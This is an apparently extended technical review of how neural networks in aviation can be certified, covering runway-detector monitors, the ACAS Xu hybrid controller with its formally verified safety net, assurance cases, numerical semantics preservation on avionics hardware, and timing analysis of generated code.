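Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the outputs they accepted were only slightly more reliable. The first two monitors did little better than discarding images at random. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

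The image-property monitor was far more useful on damaged images. It rejected all images with the strongest noise, which made the detector wrong on most of them. But it also rejected almost all images with the mildest noise, although the detector was still right on 68% of them.

Valentin and colleagues built a monitor from the patterns they had found inside their network. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor scored an image with a runway higher than an image without one in about 96% of pairs. They also use the term "out-of-model-scope", but for images that lack the features the network relies on, whether or not the output is wrong. To meet Guérin and colleagues' standard, the monitor would also have to catch images where the network had misplaced the runway's corners. Such mistakes matter for landing because, according to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels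 can put the calculated position out by hundreds of metres.

### Why the monitor needs its own assurance

If a manufacturer relies on a monitor to catch errors, a dangerous output can get through when the monitor fails. The monitor therefore needs its own requirements, tests and assurance level. These are fairly easy to provide for the approach-cone check, which compares six numbers with fixed limits, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rules. But the check needs the aeroplane's position from another source, such as satellite navigation, so it is only as reliable as that source. Like the network, a monitor fitted to data may fail to generalise, and its data may be unrepresentative.

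A monitor may also fail on the same images as the network. The monitor of internal values caught about 20% of the runway detector's errors on clean images, but only 6% with the strongest noise, because the noise had distorted the values it depends on. Even without noise, if a network mistakes a motorway for a runway because the two produce similar internal values, a monitor that checks those values may find nothing unusual.

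Monitors that examine only the image avoid this dependence, but they also miss errors. With one type of blur at medium strength, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the image-property monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors.

If a network is wrong on one image in 1,000 and its monitor misses one error in ten, the expected rate of undetected errors is one in 10,000 images. If fog makes the monitor miss every error, the rate of undetected errors in fog equals the network's error rate in fog. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the monitor's performance on the network's actual errors, separately for each main condition. The landing system also needs another source of guidance for when the monitor rejects the output.

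## Backing a neural network with a conventional safety net: the collision-avoidance case

In collision avoidance, the right answers are already in a table that industry has standardised, whereas a monitor on a runway detector has to estimate which outputs are wrong because nobody knows the right answer for a new image. French engineers could therefore compare a neural network with the table before any flight, list the situations where the two might disagree, and keep the table's answers for those situations on board. Their certification argument for this design is the most complete that the French groups have made public.

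ACAS Xu steers a drone or an air taxi away from other aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS II, which warns airliner crews of nearby traffic. A committee of RTCA (2021), the American body that publishes DO-178C, reviewed the ACAS Xu standard, numbered DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) then worked out with DEEL's certification workgroup how neural networks could replace most of the system's lookup table.

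### What the table contains

Once a second, ACAS Xu needs six measurements:

- *ρ*, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- *θ*, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading;
- *ψ*, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's;
- *v*ₒ and *v*ᵢ, the speeds of the drone and the intruder;
- *τ*, the time left before they lose vertical separation, which is 0 once they have lost it.

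The system also takes its previous advisory into account when choosing among the five available. "Clear of conflict" lets the drone continue its mission. The other four are weak and strong turns to the left or right. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Clavière, 2020) gives the turn rates as 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. In ten seconds at 438 feet per second (about 260 knots), a weak turn moves the drone about 570 feet sideways and a strong turn about 1,120 feet.

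The designers calculated the advisories in advance by dynamic programming. They modelled an encounter as a series of steps, with probabilities for how each aircraft might move, and worked backwards to find the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. The penalty is large for a collision and small for an unnecessary turn. The results fill 23 tables, which hold the penalties for going from one advisory to the next. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

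These tables take up about 4 GB. Damour and colleagues point out that very little memory of that size on the market meets avionics constraints. The latest versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers at Stanford had already shown that 45 small networks could imitate the tables. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and 13,305 parameters, so the whole set takes 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter. A Stanford team then used an exact solver, Reluplex, to prove ten properties of these networks. Damour and colleagues think these ten properties are not enough for certification, partly because nobody had linked them to the ACAS Xu standard. They use the tables themselves as the requirement. This largely removes the traceability problem, because a reviewer can look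 up what the network should do in every situation the tables list.

### Why high accuracy was not enough

Damour and colleagues trained their networks on the complete table and tested them on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but they encouraged overfitting because they wanted the networks to memorise the table as closely as possible. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases.

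Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because the table gives "clear of conflict" in 95% of situations beyond 10,000 feet. A program that never ordered a turn would also score 95% there. Below 5,000 feet, the table gives "clear of conflict" in only 15% of situations and a strong turn in 74%. The networks were less accurate at shorter distances, where an error matters most.

Abrupt steps in the cost function explain part of the difficulty. Below 5,000 feet, the cost of staying clear of conflict jumps from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance. The table also adds a fixed 4,000 for returning to "clear of conflict" after a turn. A small network tends to smooth out such steps, so it can slightly misplace the boundary between two advisories. A larger network might do better, but it would use more memory, and Damour and colleagues did not try one for this purpose.

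### The hybrid controller

They accepted these errors and designed a controller with three parts. The neural networks provide the advisory in most situations. A safety net, a conventional component, stores the original table entries for every situation where the networks might give a different advisory. A check module uses the current measurements to select between the two.

In flight, the check module tests whether the distance, bearing and heading fall inside any of its listed unsafe regions. If they do, the safety net supplies the advisory from the table; otherwise the network supplies it. The module never examines the network's output or internal values, so strange behaviour inside the network cannot cause it to make errors of the kind that noise caused in one of the runway monitors. It only compares numbers with stored limits, and engineers can develop it and the safety net under DO-178C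 in the usual way.

The safety net therefore works only if the list of unsafe regions is complete. Testing the network only at the table's entries would leave gaps, because a real encounter with an intruder almost always falls between entries.

### Proving the network box by box

To close these gaps, Damour and colleagues divided the space of situations into boxes. The edges of each box are neighbouring values in the table, so a box might contain every distance from 5,000 to 7,000 feet, combined with a small range of bearings and of headings. For each box *l*, they tried to prove that

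decisions of the network on *l* ⊆ decisions of the table on *l*

The left side is the set of advisories the network could give anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set of advisories the table gives at the box's corners. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at others, the network may give either.

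They kept *τ* at 0 and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a tool based on abstract interpretation, checked them all in about 15 minutes. It can prove the property but not disprove it, so the researchers gave the boxes it left undecided to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. These took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network. Any box that failed went into the safety net.

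DeepPoly quickly settled the regions where one advisory scored much better than the others. The exact solvers mainly handled the regions where the system commands the drone to turn, because several advisories scored nearly the same there. Most of the computing time therefore went to the encounters that matter for safety.

In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so the proof means the network matches the table exactly there. In the other 13%, about 39,500 boxes, the network may differ from the table. For example, it may give "weak left" at a corner where the table gives "strong left", provided another corner of the same box gives "weak left". Damour and colleagues describe their controller as reproducing the table exactly, but the property guarantees somewhat less than that in these boxes. The difference could be harmless where the table rates the two advisories nearly equally,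 but a box with both "strong left" and "strong right" among its corners would deserve a closer look.

The list also depends on the solvers being correct. A false proof caused by a bug would leave a dangerous box outside the safety net, and nothing on board would detect the error. This is a practical concern, since Alberti and colleagues found that two versions of Marabou, Reluplex's successor, gave contradictory answers to the same question.

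### Letting the speeds vary

The fixed speeds are the weakest part of the 2021 proof. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft receive similar advisories. This reasoning leaves room for exceptions, so it does not prove the result for slower aircraft. It also does not cover faster aircraft, although the standard allows speeds up to 600 knots.

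ANITI reported in 2023 on a version in which both speeds vary. This multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. The researchers tried several networks, trained in different ways:

| Network | Fixed speeds: boxes proved | Time | Varying speeds: boxes proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network from the Reluplex study | 84% | 5 days | Not finished | Over a year |
| Trained against adversarial inputs | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
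| Built with deel-lip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The deel-lip library, which limits how strongly a network reacts to its input, made verification almost 280 times as fast as for the earlier network at fixed speeds. A certification team may have to repeat the whole proof after each change to the training, so a network that takes three days to verify is far more practical than one that takes a year. DEEL developed the library to make classifiers robust, but here its main benefit is that the proof finishes. The proof with varying speeds still keeps *τ* at 0.

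### How large the safety net becomes

The check module stores each box as its lowest and highest corners. Each corner has three measurements of four bytes each, so a box takes 24 bytes. Damour and colleagues give 974 kB for the unsafe boxes of the earlier network, or about 40,600 boxes, and only about 4 kB for each of their own two networks. Christensen and colleagues, describing the same study, give 162 kB and 39 kB for those two. All these figures are far smaller than 4 GB.

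However, they apply only to fixed speeds. With varying speeds, the adversarially trained network leaves about 2.4 million boxes unproved. Each box has five measurements and needs 40 bytes, so the corners alone would take about 97 MB, roughly 40 times as much as the 45 original networks. That could still fit on an avionics computer, but the conventional part of the controller would be much larger than the learned part. In this design, every box where a proof attempt fails adds to the safety net, even if the network in fact behaves correctly there.

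### Turning the evidence into an argument

Proof results alone do not show that a system complies with the rules. Somebody also has to explain why the property is the right one, why the tools can be trusted, and what happens to the boxes that failed. Damour and colleagues do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. Jenn (2022), in *Assurance cases*, sees a particular opportunity for such arguments in AI, where new problems call for new engineering practices and users need help choosing techniques that suit the actual risks.

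Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a diagram. In the most common notation, defined in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal at the top divides into smaller goals by means of a stated strategy, until each one rests on a piece of evidence, called a solution. Damour and colleagues use a variant from RESSAC, a European project that contributed to the FAA's work on overarching properties:

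| Element | Role |
|---|---|
| Claim | A statement the applicant wants the authority to accept |
| Reasoning | Why the claim follows from the elements below it |
| Backing | Why the authority should trust that reasoning |
| Evidence | A document, such as a test report or a proof result |
| Defeater | A circumstance in which the claim might be false |
| Context | Definitions, and the conditions in which the argument applies |

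The complete case has 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems. The paper includes only a few branches. One supports the claim that the developers have identified and mitigated the real situations in which the networks are not robust.

To identify possibly unsafe situations, the developers divide the input space into boxes and check the property on each. If the property holds, every advisory the network can give in that box is acceptable. If it does not, they treat the situations in the box as possibly unsafe. In those situations, the controller switches to the safety net, which contains the approved entries. The proof results are evidence for the identification, and the architecture is evidence for the mitigation. A reviewer might also want backing for the use of the solvers, such as a demonstration that their method never accepts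 a false property.

This layout makes it easier to find a weak step. A reviewer who doubts that two fixed speeds represent all encounters can point to where the argument relies on them. In a conventional file of test reports, the same assumption might be buried in an appendix. But a tidy diagram can also make a thin argument look thorough, and the number of elements is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence at the bottom.

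Another branch shows how a defeater works. Authorities have recognised the standardised table, so one could claim that a network reproducing it needs no further validation. The defeater is that agreement with standardised data may not be enough, because nobody can trace how the network produces its outputs. In response, the team built a simulator that runs the same encounters with the hybrid controller and with the full table, and compares what the aircraft do.

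Unlike the box-by-box proof, the simulation covers the sequence of decisions that makes up an encounter. Each advisory changes the drone's path and therefore the next measurements. A slightly early turn might be acceptable by itself but lead to a situation that the original system would never have reached.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) presents a proof method for such sequences. The method starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, finds every advisory the network could give for that set, and calculates where the aircraft could be at the next decision. It then repeats the process. If the calculated sets never include a collision, the system is safe for every encounter that begins in the starting set. Damour and colleagues planned to add this kind of analysis to their certification evidence.

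In 2022 part of the same team adapted the argument to the joint industry standard that EUROCAE and SAE are drafting. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) turns the argument into patterns, which are reusable outlines that an applicant fills in with its own evidence. It then fills them in for ACAS Xu, so that an objective about generalisation, for example, points to the results of the formal proof. Some of the team belonged to the drafting group, but the team describes the paper as its own free interpretation of an unfinished text and warns that the final standard may require changes.

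Its scope may be a bigger obstacle than its wording. Christensen and colleagues note that a wrong advisory could have catastrophic consequences. A catastrophic classification normally leads to DAL A, but EASA's Issue 2 and the August 2025 draft both stop at DAL C. On that reading, both documents would exclude one of the best-verified neural networks in aviation because of its function, regardless of the evidence.

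### A public version from Germany

Damour and colleagues did not publish their code, so other researchers could not easily check or extend their results. Christensen and colleagues, at the German aerospace centre DLR, released a complete implementation in 2026. They used two simplified public systems, HCAS for horizontal avoidance and VCAS for vertical avoidance, and tried networks of many sizes to find the best balance between the network and the table of exceptions.

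A better network needs fewer exceptions, but a larger network itself takes more memory. The best results came from networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons, trained to output only the best advisory instead of the cost of each one.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks reproduce, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
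| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than a 4 GiB table, and the vertical one is about 18 times smaller. Both would fit on the 512 MB computer.

The comparison is generous to the safety nets, though, because the 4 GiB table covers more situations than these simplified systems do. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. It has about 2.15 million entries, and VCAS has 36.5 million. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets that are supposed to save memory. Christensen and colleagues propose a more compact format that would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller than its plain list. The HCAS networks would still be larger than the HCAS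 list, even without any exceptions.

Compression becomes more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the real ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion situations for each network, so a plain list would take 1.2 GB per network, or 48 GB for 40 networks. If the networks still got 0.35% of situations wrong, each would have 4.2 million exceptions. At 13 bytes per exception, the smallest size they give for HCAS, the exceptions alone would take about 2.2 GB for all 40 networks, and they expect further compression is possible. The accuracy could be different on a larger table, and they say their figures do not predict the size of a certified product.

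The study supports the safety argument more strongly than the memory saving. The researchers ran every network on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. This corrects even a poor network, though the list of exceptions is longer. They argue that this meets EASA's objective LM-04, which requires a generalisation bound. Their system has no untested inputs, so the gap between tested and actual performance is zero.

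EASA has not ruled on this claim. The proposed Issue 3 splits the objective into two bounds, one calculated before testing and one checked afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect their method to satisfy the second but concede that the theoretical bounds for the first are still too loose for large networks.

### Between the table entries

The zero gap applies only at the table's entries. Real distances and angles fall between them, so the German system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value before it consults the network or the exceptions. The original system instead interpolates, which means that it calculates intermediate costs from the neighbouring entries. An invented example shows how the results can differ:

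| Distance | Cost of clear of conflict | Cost of weak left | Cost of strong left | Cheapest advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft (in the table) | 90 | 50 | 40 | Strong left |
| 6,000 ft (interpolated) | 50 | 40 | 50 | Weak left |
| 7,000 ft (in the table) | 10 | 30 | 60 | Clear of conflict |

At 6,000 feet, the original system gives "weak left". The German system gives "clear of conflict" at 6,010 feet, because it rounds up to 7,000, and "strong left" at 5,990 feet, because it rounds down to 5,000. It never gives "weak left" between 5,000 and 7,000 feet.

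The 5,000 and 7,000-foot entries are neighbours in HCAS, so this rounding can shift the distance by up to 1,000 feet. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 200 feet per second, close that distance in 2.5 seconds. The steps are wider further out. Between the entries at 48,000 and 56,000 feet, the shift can reach 4,000 feet, or ten seconds at the same speeds. Bearing and heading have steps of 9 degrees, and a bearing error of half a step puts an intruder 20,000 feet away about 1,570 feet to one side of its true position. An aircraft near the midpoint between two entries could also receive alternating advisories if its sensors are slightly noisy.

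The rounding is not necessarily dangerous. A late or abrupt turn may still avoid the collision, and the system makes a new decision every second. But the check at the table's entries cannot show that the aircraft will avoid the collision. To show that, the manufacturer would have to simulate encounters or prove that whole sequences of decisions are safe, with the rounding included.

The French proof holds for every point in a box, so the network can use the real measurements without rounding. Its weakness is that a box near a boundary can allow more than one advisory, and the network may give any of them anywhere in the box. In the example, the network could give "clear of conflict" or "strong left" anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000 feet. If it gave "weak left", as the original system does, it would fail the check and the box would go into the safety net. The German method gives one predictable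 answer for each situation, but only for rounded measurements. Christensen and colleagues leave a check over continuous ranges to future work.

### Tasks that have no table

Pagetti calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)". A surrogate model is a network that replaces an existing calculation, and the golden truth is the set of correct answers engineers can check it against. The same workgroup also studied railway signal recognition, where it had no table of answers. That study produced requirements for datasets and ways of calculating statistical guarantees.

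The method is impossible with camera images for two reasons. Even a small image has thousands of values to divide into ranges, which creates too many boxes to compute. And nobody could say which boxes contain a runway, even with unlimited computing power, so the developers would have nothing to store in the safety net.

Even a surrogate network is useful only if the table it copies is good. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) criticises the ACAS Xu table for dividing continuous measurements into artificial steps and considering only one intruder, although a drone may meet several. A network that copies the table perfectly has the same faults. If a developer trained a network to handle several intruders better than the table does, the safety net would treat each improvement as an error and replace it with the table's answer.

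The approach therefore suits functions where engineers already know the right answers but find them too large to store or too slow to calculate. Damour and colleagues intend to apply it to other critical systems based on tables. The braking estimate in Vidot's thesis is another candidate, because that network also replaces an existing calculation. It outputs a distance instead of one of five advisories, so the engineers would first have to decide how large a difference counts as an error. The network would also need few enough inputs for them to cover every combination.

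A conventional component can still protect an aircraft without a complete table if engineers know when it can take over. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues studied a flight controller that switches between a neural network and a classical control law. Engineers know in advance a zone in which the classical law keeps the aircraft from stalling or exceeding its structural limits. The network may fly the aircraft only as long as the classical law could bring it back to this zone within a fixed time, so engineers don't need a list of the network's mistakes.

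That design needs a reliable measurement of the aircraft's state. A vision-based landing system often lacks such a measurement, because its purpose is to supply the position. The switch would then depend on another source, as the approach-cone check does. Where formal verification cannot be applied, ANITI proposes good learning practices that give "some confidence on the model". This is a much weaker basis for certification than the ACAS Xu proof.

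## Moving the trained model onto an on-board computer

Developers test a network and prove properties of it on their own workstations, then move it to an avionics computer with a different processor and compiler, and sometimes a less precise number format. If the move changes the network's outputs, the evidence no longer applies to the network in the aircraft. EASA's objectives and the draft industry standard, ED-324, therefore require developers to show semantics preservation: the model on the target computer must compute the same function as the model they trained and verified. For ACAS Xu, where networks replace a table too large for almost any avionics memory, the box-by-box proof applies to the on-board networks only if they meet this requirement.

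### How the answers can change

Developers usually export a trained network to a file that lists its operations and weights, most commonly in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. Two programs can read the same file differently. For example, when a network slides a small filter over an image, the program must add pixels at the edges. If one program adds them on both sides and another only on the right, the detected runway may shift by a pixel. *TorchLean* (2026), which presents a framework for proving properties of networks, cites studies of real bugs in which such padding conventions, wrong array sizes and faulty number conversions were typical causes.

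Rounding is another source of differences. Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. With this format, the order of a three-term sum can change the result:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should give −99,999,999. Near that size, the numbers the computer can represent are 8 apart, so it rounds the result back to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and a compiler or a parallel processor can change the order in which they are added to save time. The numbers in a network are usually closer in size than these, so reordering changes the result only slightly, but that is enough to change a decision when two scores are nearly equal.

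Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, rounding once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the computer first rounds the product to 1.02, and 0.0001 if it keeps the full product, 1.0201. The compiler usually decides whether to use this instruction, so a new compiler setting can change a network's output even if the network itself stays the same.

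Engineers may also reduce the precision to save memory and time. A signed 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, so someone must specify the result of 127 + 1. According to an abstract for the 2026 DATE workshop *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, compiler settings and numerical precision can change how often radiation-induced hardware faults make a network fail on graphics processors and reconfigurable chips. A safety engineer would therefore have to reassess the hardware failure rate even after a change made only for speed.

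### Exact and approximate copies

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), by Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, sets out what a manufacturer would have to show. It starts from the machine learning model description, a document that the draft standard places between the two Vs of the development process. The description lists every operation, how the operations connect, and the trained weights, and it leaves out matters that concern only training, such as the loss function. The software team uses it as an exact specification of what to compute, which nobody could write in words for the runway detector. The description gives no assurance that what the detector identifies is a runway.

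A description can be more or less detailed. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations, on ideal numbers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
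| SL3 | The use of registers and special instructions, and the rounding rule |

If the trained and target models match at SL3, their outputs are bit-for-bit identical, so the verification results carry over without any allowance for differences. However, the team has to find out exactly how the training software performs its arithmetic and reproduce it. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the work applies only to one version of that software, which changes regularly.

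Their alternative allows small differences. The target model preserves the semantics if it implements the description and still meets every performance limit that the trained model met on the verification data. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct answer, *f*₁(*x*) the trained model's answer and *f*₂(*x*) the target model's. Then

|*f*₂(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| + |*f*₂(*x*) − *f*₁(*x*)|

If the limit on the error is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the implemented model's output may differ from the trained model's by up to 0.45. The trained model therefore has to perform better than required, to leave room for the error that implementation adds. The designer supplies the limits, and the implementation engineer calculates the permitted difference *ε* for each performance measure and applies the smallest. For an object detector, the engineer can shift the corners of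 each predicted box by *ε* in the worst direction and check whether enough boxes still overlap the true ones.

The researchers tried this on an early version of a helicopter weight estimator. The strictest requirement concerned *R*², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains, and it gave an *ε* of 0.008. They compared the versions on 4,288 samples:

| Number format | Computer | Largest difference | Accepted |
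|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | NXP T1042, an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (8 binary digits of precision) | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | No |

The formula behind the 0.008 uses the model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the differences made every estimate less accurate, the safe margin would be only about 0.003. The differences in the 32-bit version are far below either figure, but those in a 16-bit floating-point version would leave almost no margin.

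A permitted difference *ε* between the two versions' scores can also extend a proof about the trained model to the version on the target computer. If a prover shows that the highest score leads by more than 2*ε* everywhere in a box of inputs, the decision can't change there, because the move lowers that score by at most *ε* and raises any other by at most *ε*. This requires the difference to stay within *ε* for every input in the box, but Valot and colleagues measured it only on test inputs and leave a sound proof to future work. Until such a proof exists, engineers can measure the difference on far more inputs than the test set contains, since comparing two versions of a model requires no labels.

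### SONNX: an exchange format with exact definitions

The researchers chose ONNX for their model description because the common training tools support it. They found that it describes the mathematics reasonably well but sometimes omits critical details, and that it doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the format for stating properties to be proved, has the same problem because its definitions depend on those of ONNX. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no complete mathematical definition of what a file computes.

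A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a restricted profile of the format for critical systems. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA, CEA and the University of Minho. The group describes each operator in words, mathematics and examples, and states which inputs and settings the profile allows. SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the public code for a 2026 paper, shows the next steps. Researchers write two formal versions of an operator in Why3, the program-verification platform on which CEA built CAISAR. One version defines the mathematical result, and the other describes an implementation with arrays and loops. They prove that the second version always agrees with the first, then extract C code from the second.

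A second paper does the same for whole networks. Its abstract version does not fix the order in which independent operations run, and the researchers prove that their concrete version is deterministic and correct. A manufacturer can use the resulting code as a reference for testing a faster implementation. The published example covers only some operators and one very simple model, a logistic regression, so a manufacturer could not yet use it for a runway detector.

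Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, call the profile promising but describe it as a proprietary format that few machine learning developers use. They also argue that its rigid definitions of the algorithms rule out optimisations for particular hardware. Valot also co-authored a paper presenting SONNX. The working group says it aims to meet industrial and safety needs without diverging from standard ONNX, which would answer the first objection if it succeeds. The second is harder to avoid, because a team that changes the order of the sums for speed loses exact agreement with the reference and has to rely on a permitted difference.

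### ACETONE and the worst-case execution time

The code also has to finish on time. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest a program can take on a given processor, whatever its input. Measurements alone can't establish it, because the slowest case may not occur during the tests. Engineers therefore use a static analysis tool, which calculates an upper limit from the compiled program and a model of the processor.

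*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a code generator designed for timing analysis. It converts the description of a trained feed-forward network, in which data pass through each layer once, into equivalent C code. Such a network suits timing analysis because it does nearly the same work for every input. A layer that connects each of 50 neurons to 50 others always performs 2,500 multiplications. If each multiplication takes at most 10 processor clock cycles, together they take at most 25,000.

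The developers tried three ways of writing the code. The first used one generic routine that looked up the function for each layer at run time, the second wrote the layers out one after another, and the third also unrolled the loops into long sequences of instructions. They chose the second. It gives each layer its own group of loops, so a reviewer can match the layer to the model description, and it puts the weights in separate C files.

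ANITI published a comparison with two other code generators, in which OTAWA, a timing analysis tool, calculated the limits. The figures are in millions of processor cycles for one run of the network:

| | Small ACAS Xu network | LeNet-5 | CifarNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACETONE, measured | 0.53 | 12.2 | 233 |
| Keras2c, measured | 1.10 | 25.8 | 642 |
| uTVM, measured | 0.68 | 10.2 | 194 |
| ACETONE, calculated limit | 6.1 | 166 | 3,019 |
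| Keras2c, calculated limit | 36.8 | 1,160 | 97,959 |
| uTVM, calculated limit | 6.8 | 113 | 3,216 |

In the measurements, the Keras2c code took two to three times as long to run as the ACETONE code, but its calculated limit was 6 to 32 times as high. Keras2c looks up each layer's function while running, so OTAWA has to assume that every call goes to the slowest layer of its type. ACETONE and uTVM avoid this problem and performed about equally well. The researchers measured the times on one processor and calculated the limits for a simpler one, so the table can't show how far the limits are above the true worst case.

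On a processor with 100 million cycles a second, the limit for the ACAS Xu network would be 61 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a system that decides once a second. For CifarNet, which classifies very small pictures, the limit would be about 30 seconds. Later versions of ACETONE turn the image filters into matrix multiplications, which can be faster but may need more memory. De Albuquerque Silva's thesis, announced by the Toulouse aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, adds a formal method for counting memory accesses and cache misses, which cause delays because the data are not in the processor's fast memory.

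Using several processor cores at once can also save time. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) say in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that aviation is moving to multi-core processors but is not yet ready for dedicated AI accelerators. Their extension sets which core runs each layer, and when, before the flight. Suppose two halves of a layer take 4 milliseconds each, and sending a result to the other core takes 1 millisecond. Two cores then finish in 5 milliseconds, while one core would take 8. The program can also run the same layer on both cores if repeating the calculation is quicker than sending its result.

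Finding the best schedule is an NP-complete problem, but the researchers' method can handle several hundred layers, more than they expect in practice. The user has to divide the layers beforehand, because a network such as LeNet-5 is a single chain in which each layer can start only after the previous one finishes. The cores also share memory and can delay one another, which is a harder problem for certification. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin to every calculated time to cover these delays and leave the precise study of interference out of scope. The limit is therefore reliable only if the margin is large enough, which a manufacturer would have to justify for its own processor.

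Some groups are preparing for accelerators anyway. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) extended NNEF, another exchange format, so that engineers can trace how they split a network across parallel hardware. They tried the extension on an Nvidia Xavier board. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) presents an accelerator with an open design and treats compliance with DO-254 and DO-178C as a main consideration for its compiler.

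### AIDGE: one open chain of tools

A manufacturer needs more than a code generator, because the model may be compressed, converted or rearranged before the code is generated. AIDGE is an open-source French platform meant to cover every step from training to deployment on the target computer. It comes from DeepGreen, a state-funded project with about twenty partners that is due to run until 2027.

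The main training frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are also open source. But Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues point out in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* that the modules that install these frameworks' networks on hardware are either proprietary or hard to inspect. An applicant who can't see what such a module does to the model can't easily show that the changes are harmless. The project also has the political aim of making French and European industry less dependent on American software and the chips it runs best on.

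Perotto and colleagues set four requirements for the platform. Every operation must be deterministic, so the user controls all random choices, including those in training. Each layer must keep the same label from the trained model to the source code. The platform must record every step and its settings so others can repeat it, and it must formally define each model and operation. They also want it to produce documents that an applicant can put directly into an assurance case, although in 2024 they described this work as in its first steps.

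By 2026 the platform had adopted ACETONE's approach to traceability and timing, according to the workshop programme published by DATE. Its developers also say it supports the safe ONNX profile and can test a network under simulated hardware faults. Using one platform for everything makes the records easier to follow, but a bug in a shared component can then affect both the model and the evidence about it. Under DO-178C, a manufacturer that wants to skip a check because a tool has done the work must first qualify the tool, even if its code is open source.

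### The helicopter weight estimator

The most detailed industrial example comes from Airbus Helicopters. A helicopter has no on-board sensor for its weight, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and help engineers calculate the remaining life of mechanical parts. The company trained a network on data from its worldwide fleet to estimate the weight during take-off.

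| | 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart |
| Output | Weight, between the empty weight and the maximum take-off weight |
| Assurance level | DAL C, assumed |
| Target computers | NXP T1042 at 900 MHz and Texas Instruments TMS570 at 300 MHz |
| Average error | 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight (limit 3%) |
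| Variation explained (*R*²) | 84.9% (at least 80% required) |
| Time allowed | 1 millisecond |

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. This one reads the 25 moments both forwards and backwards, and a final layer combines the results. Valot and colleagues describe this structure but don't give the number of parameters. The version in the 2025 study had three LSTM layers and 20 inputs.

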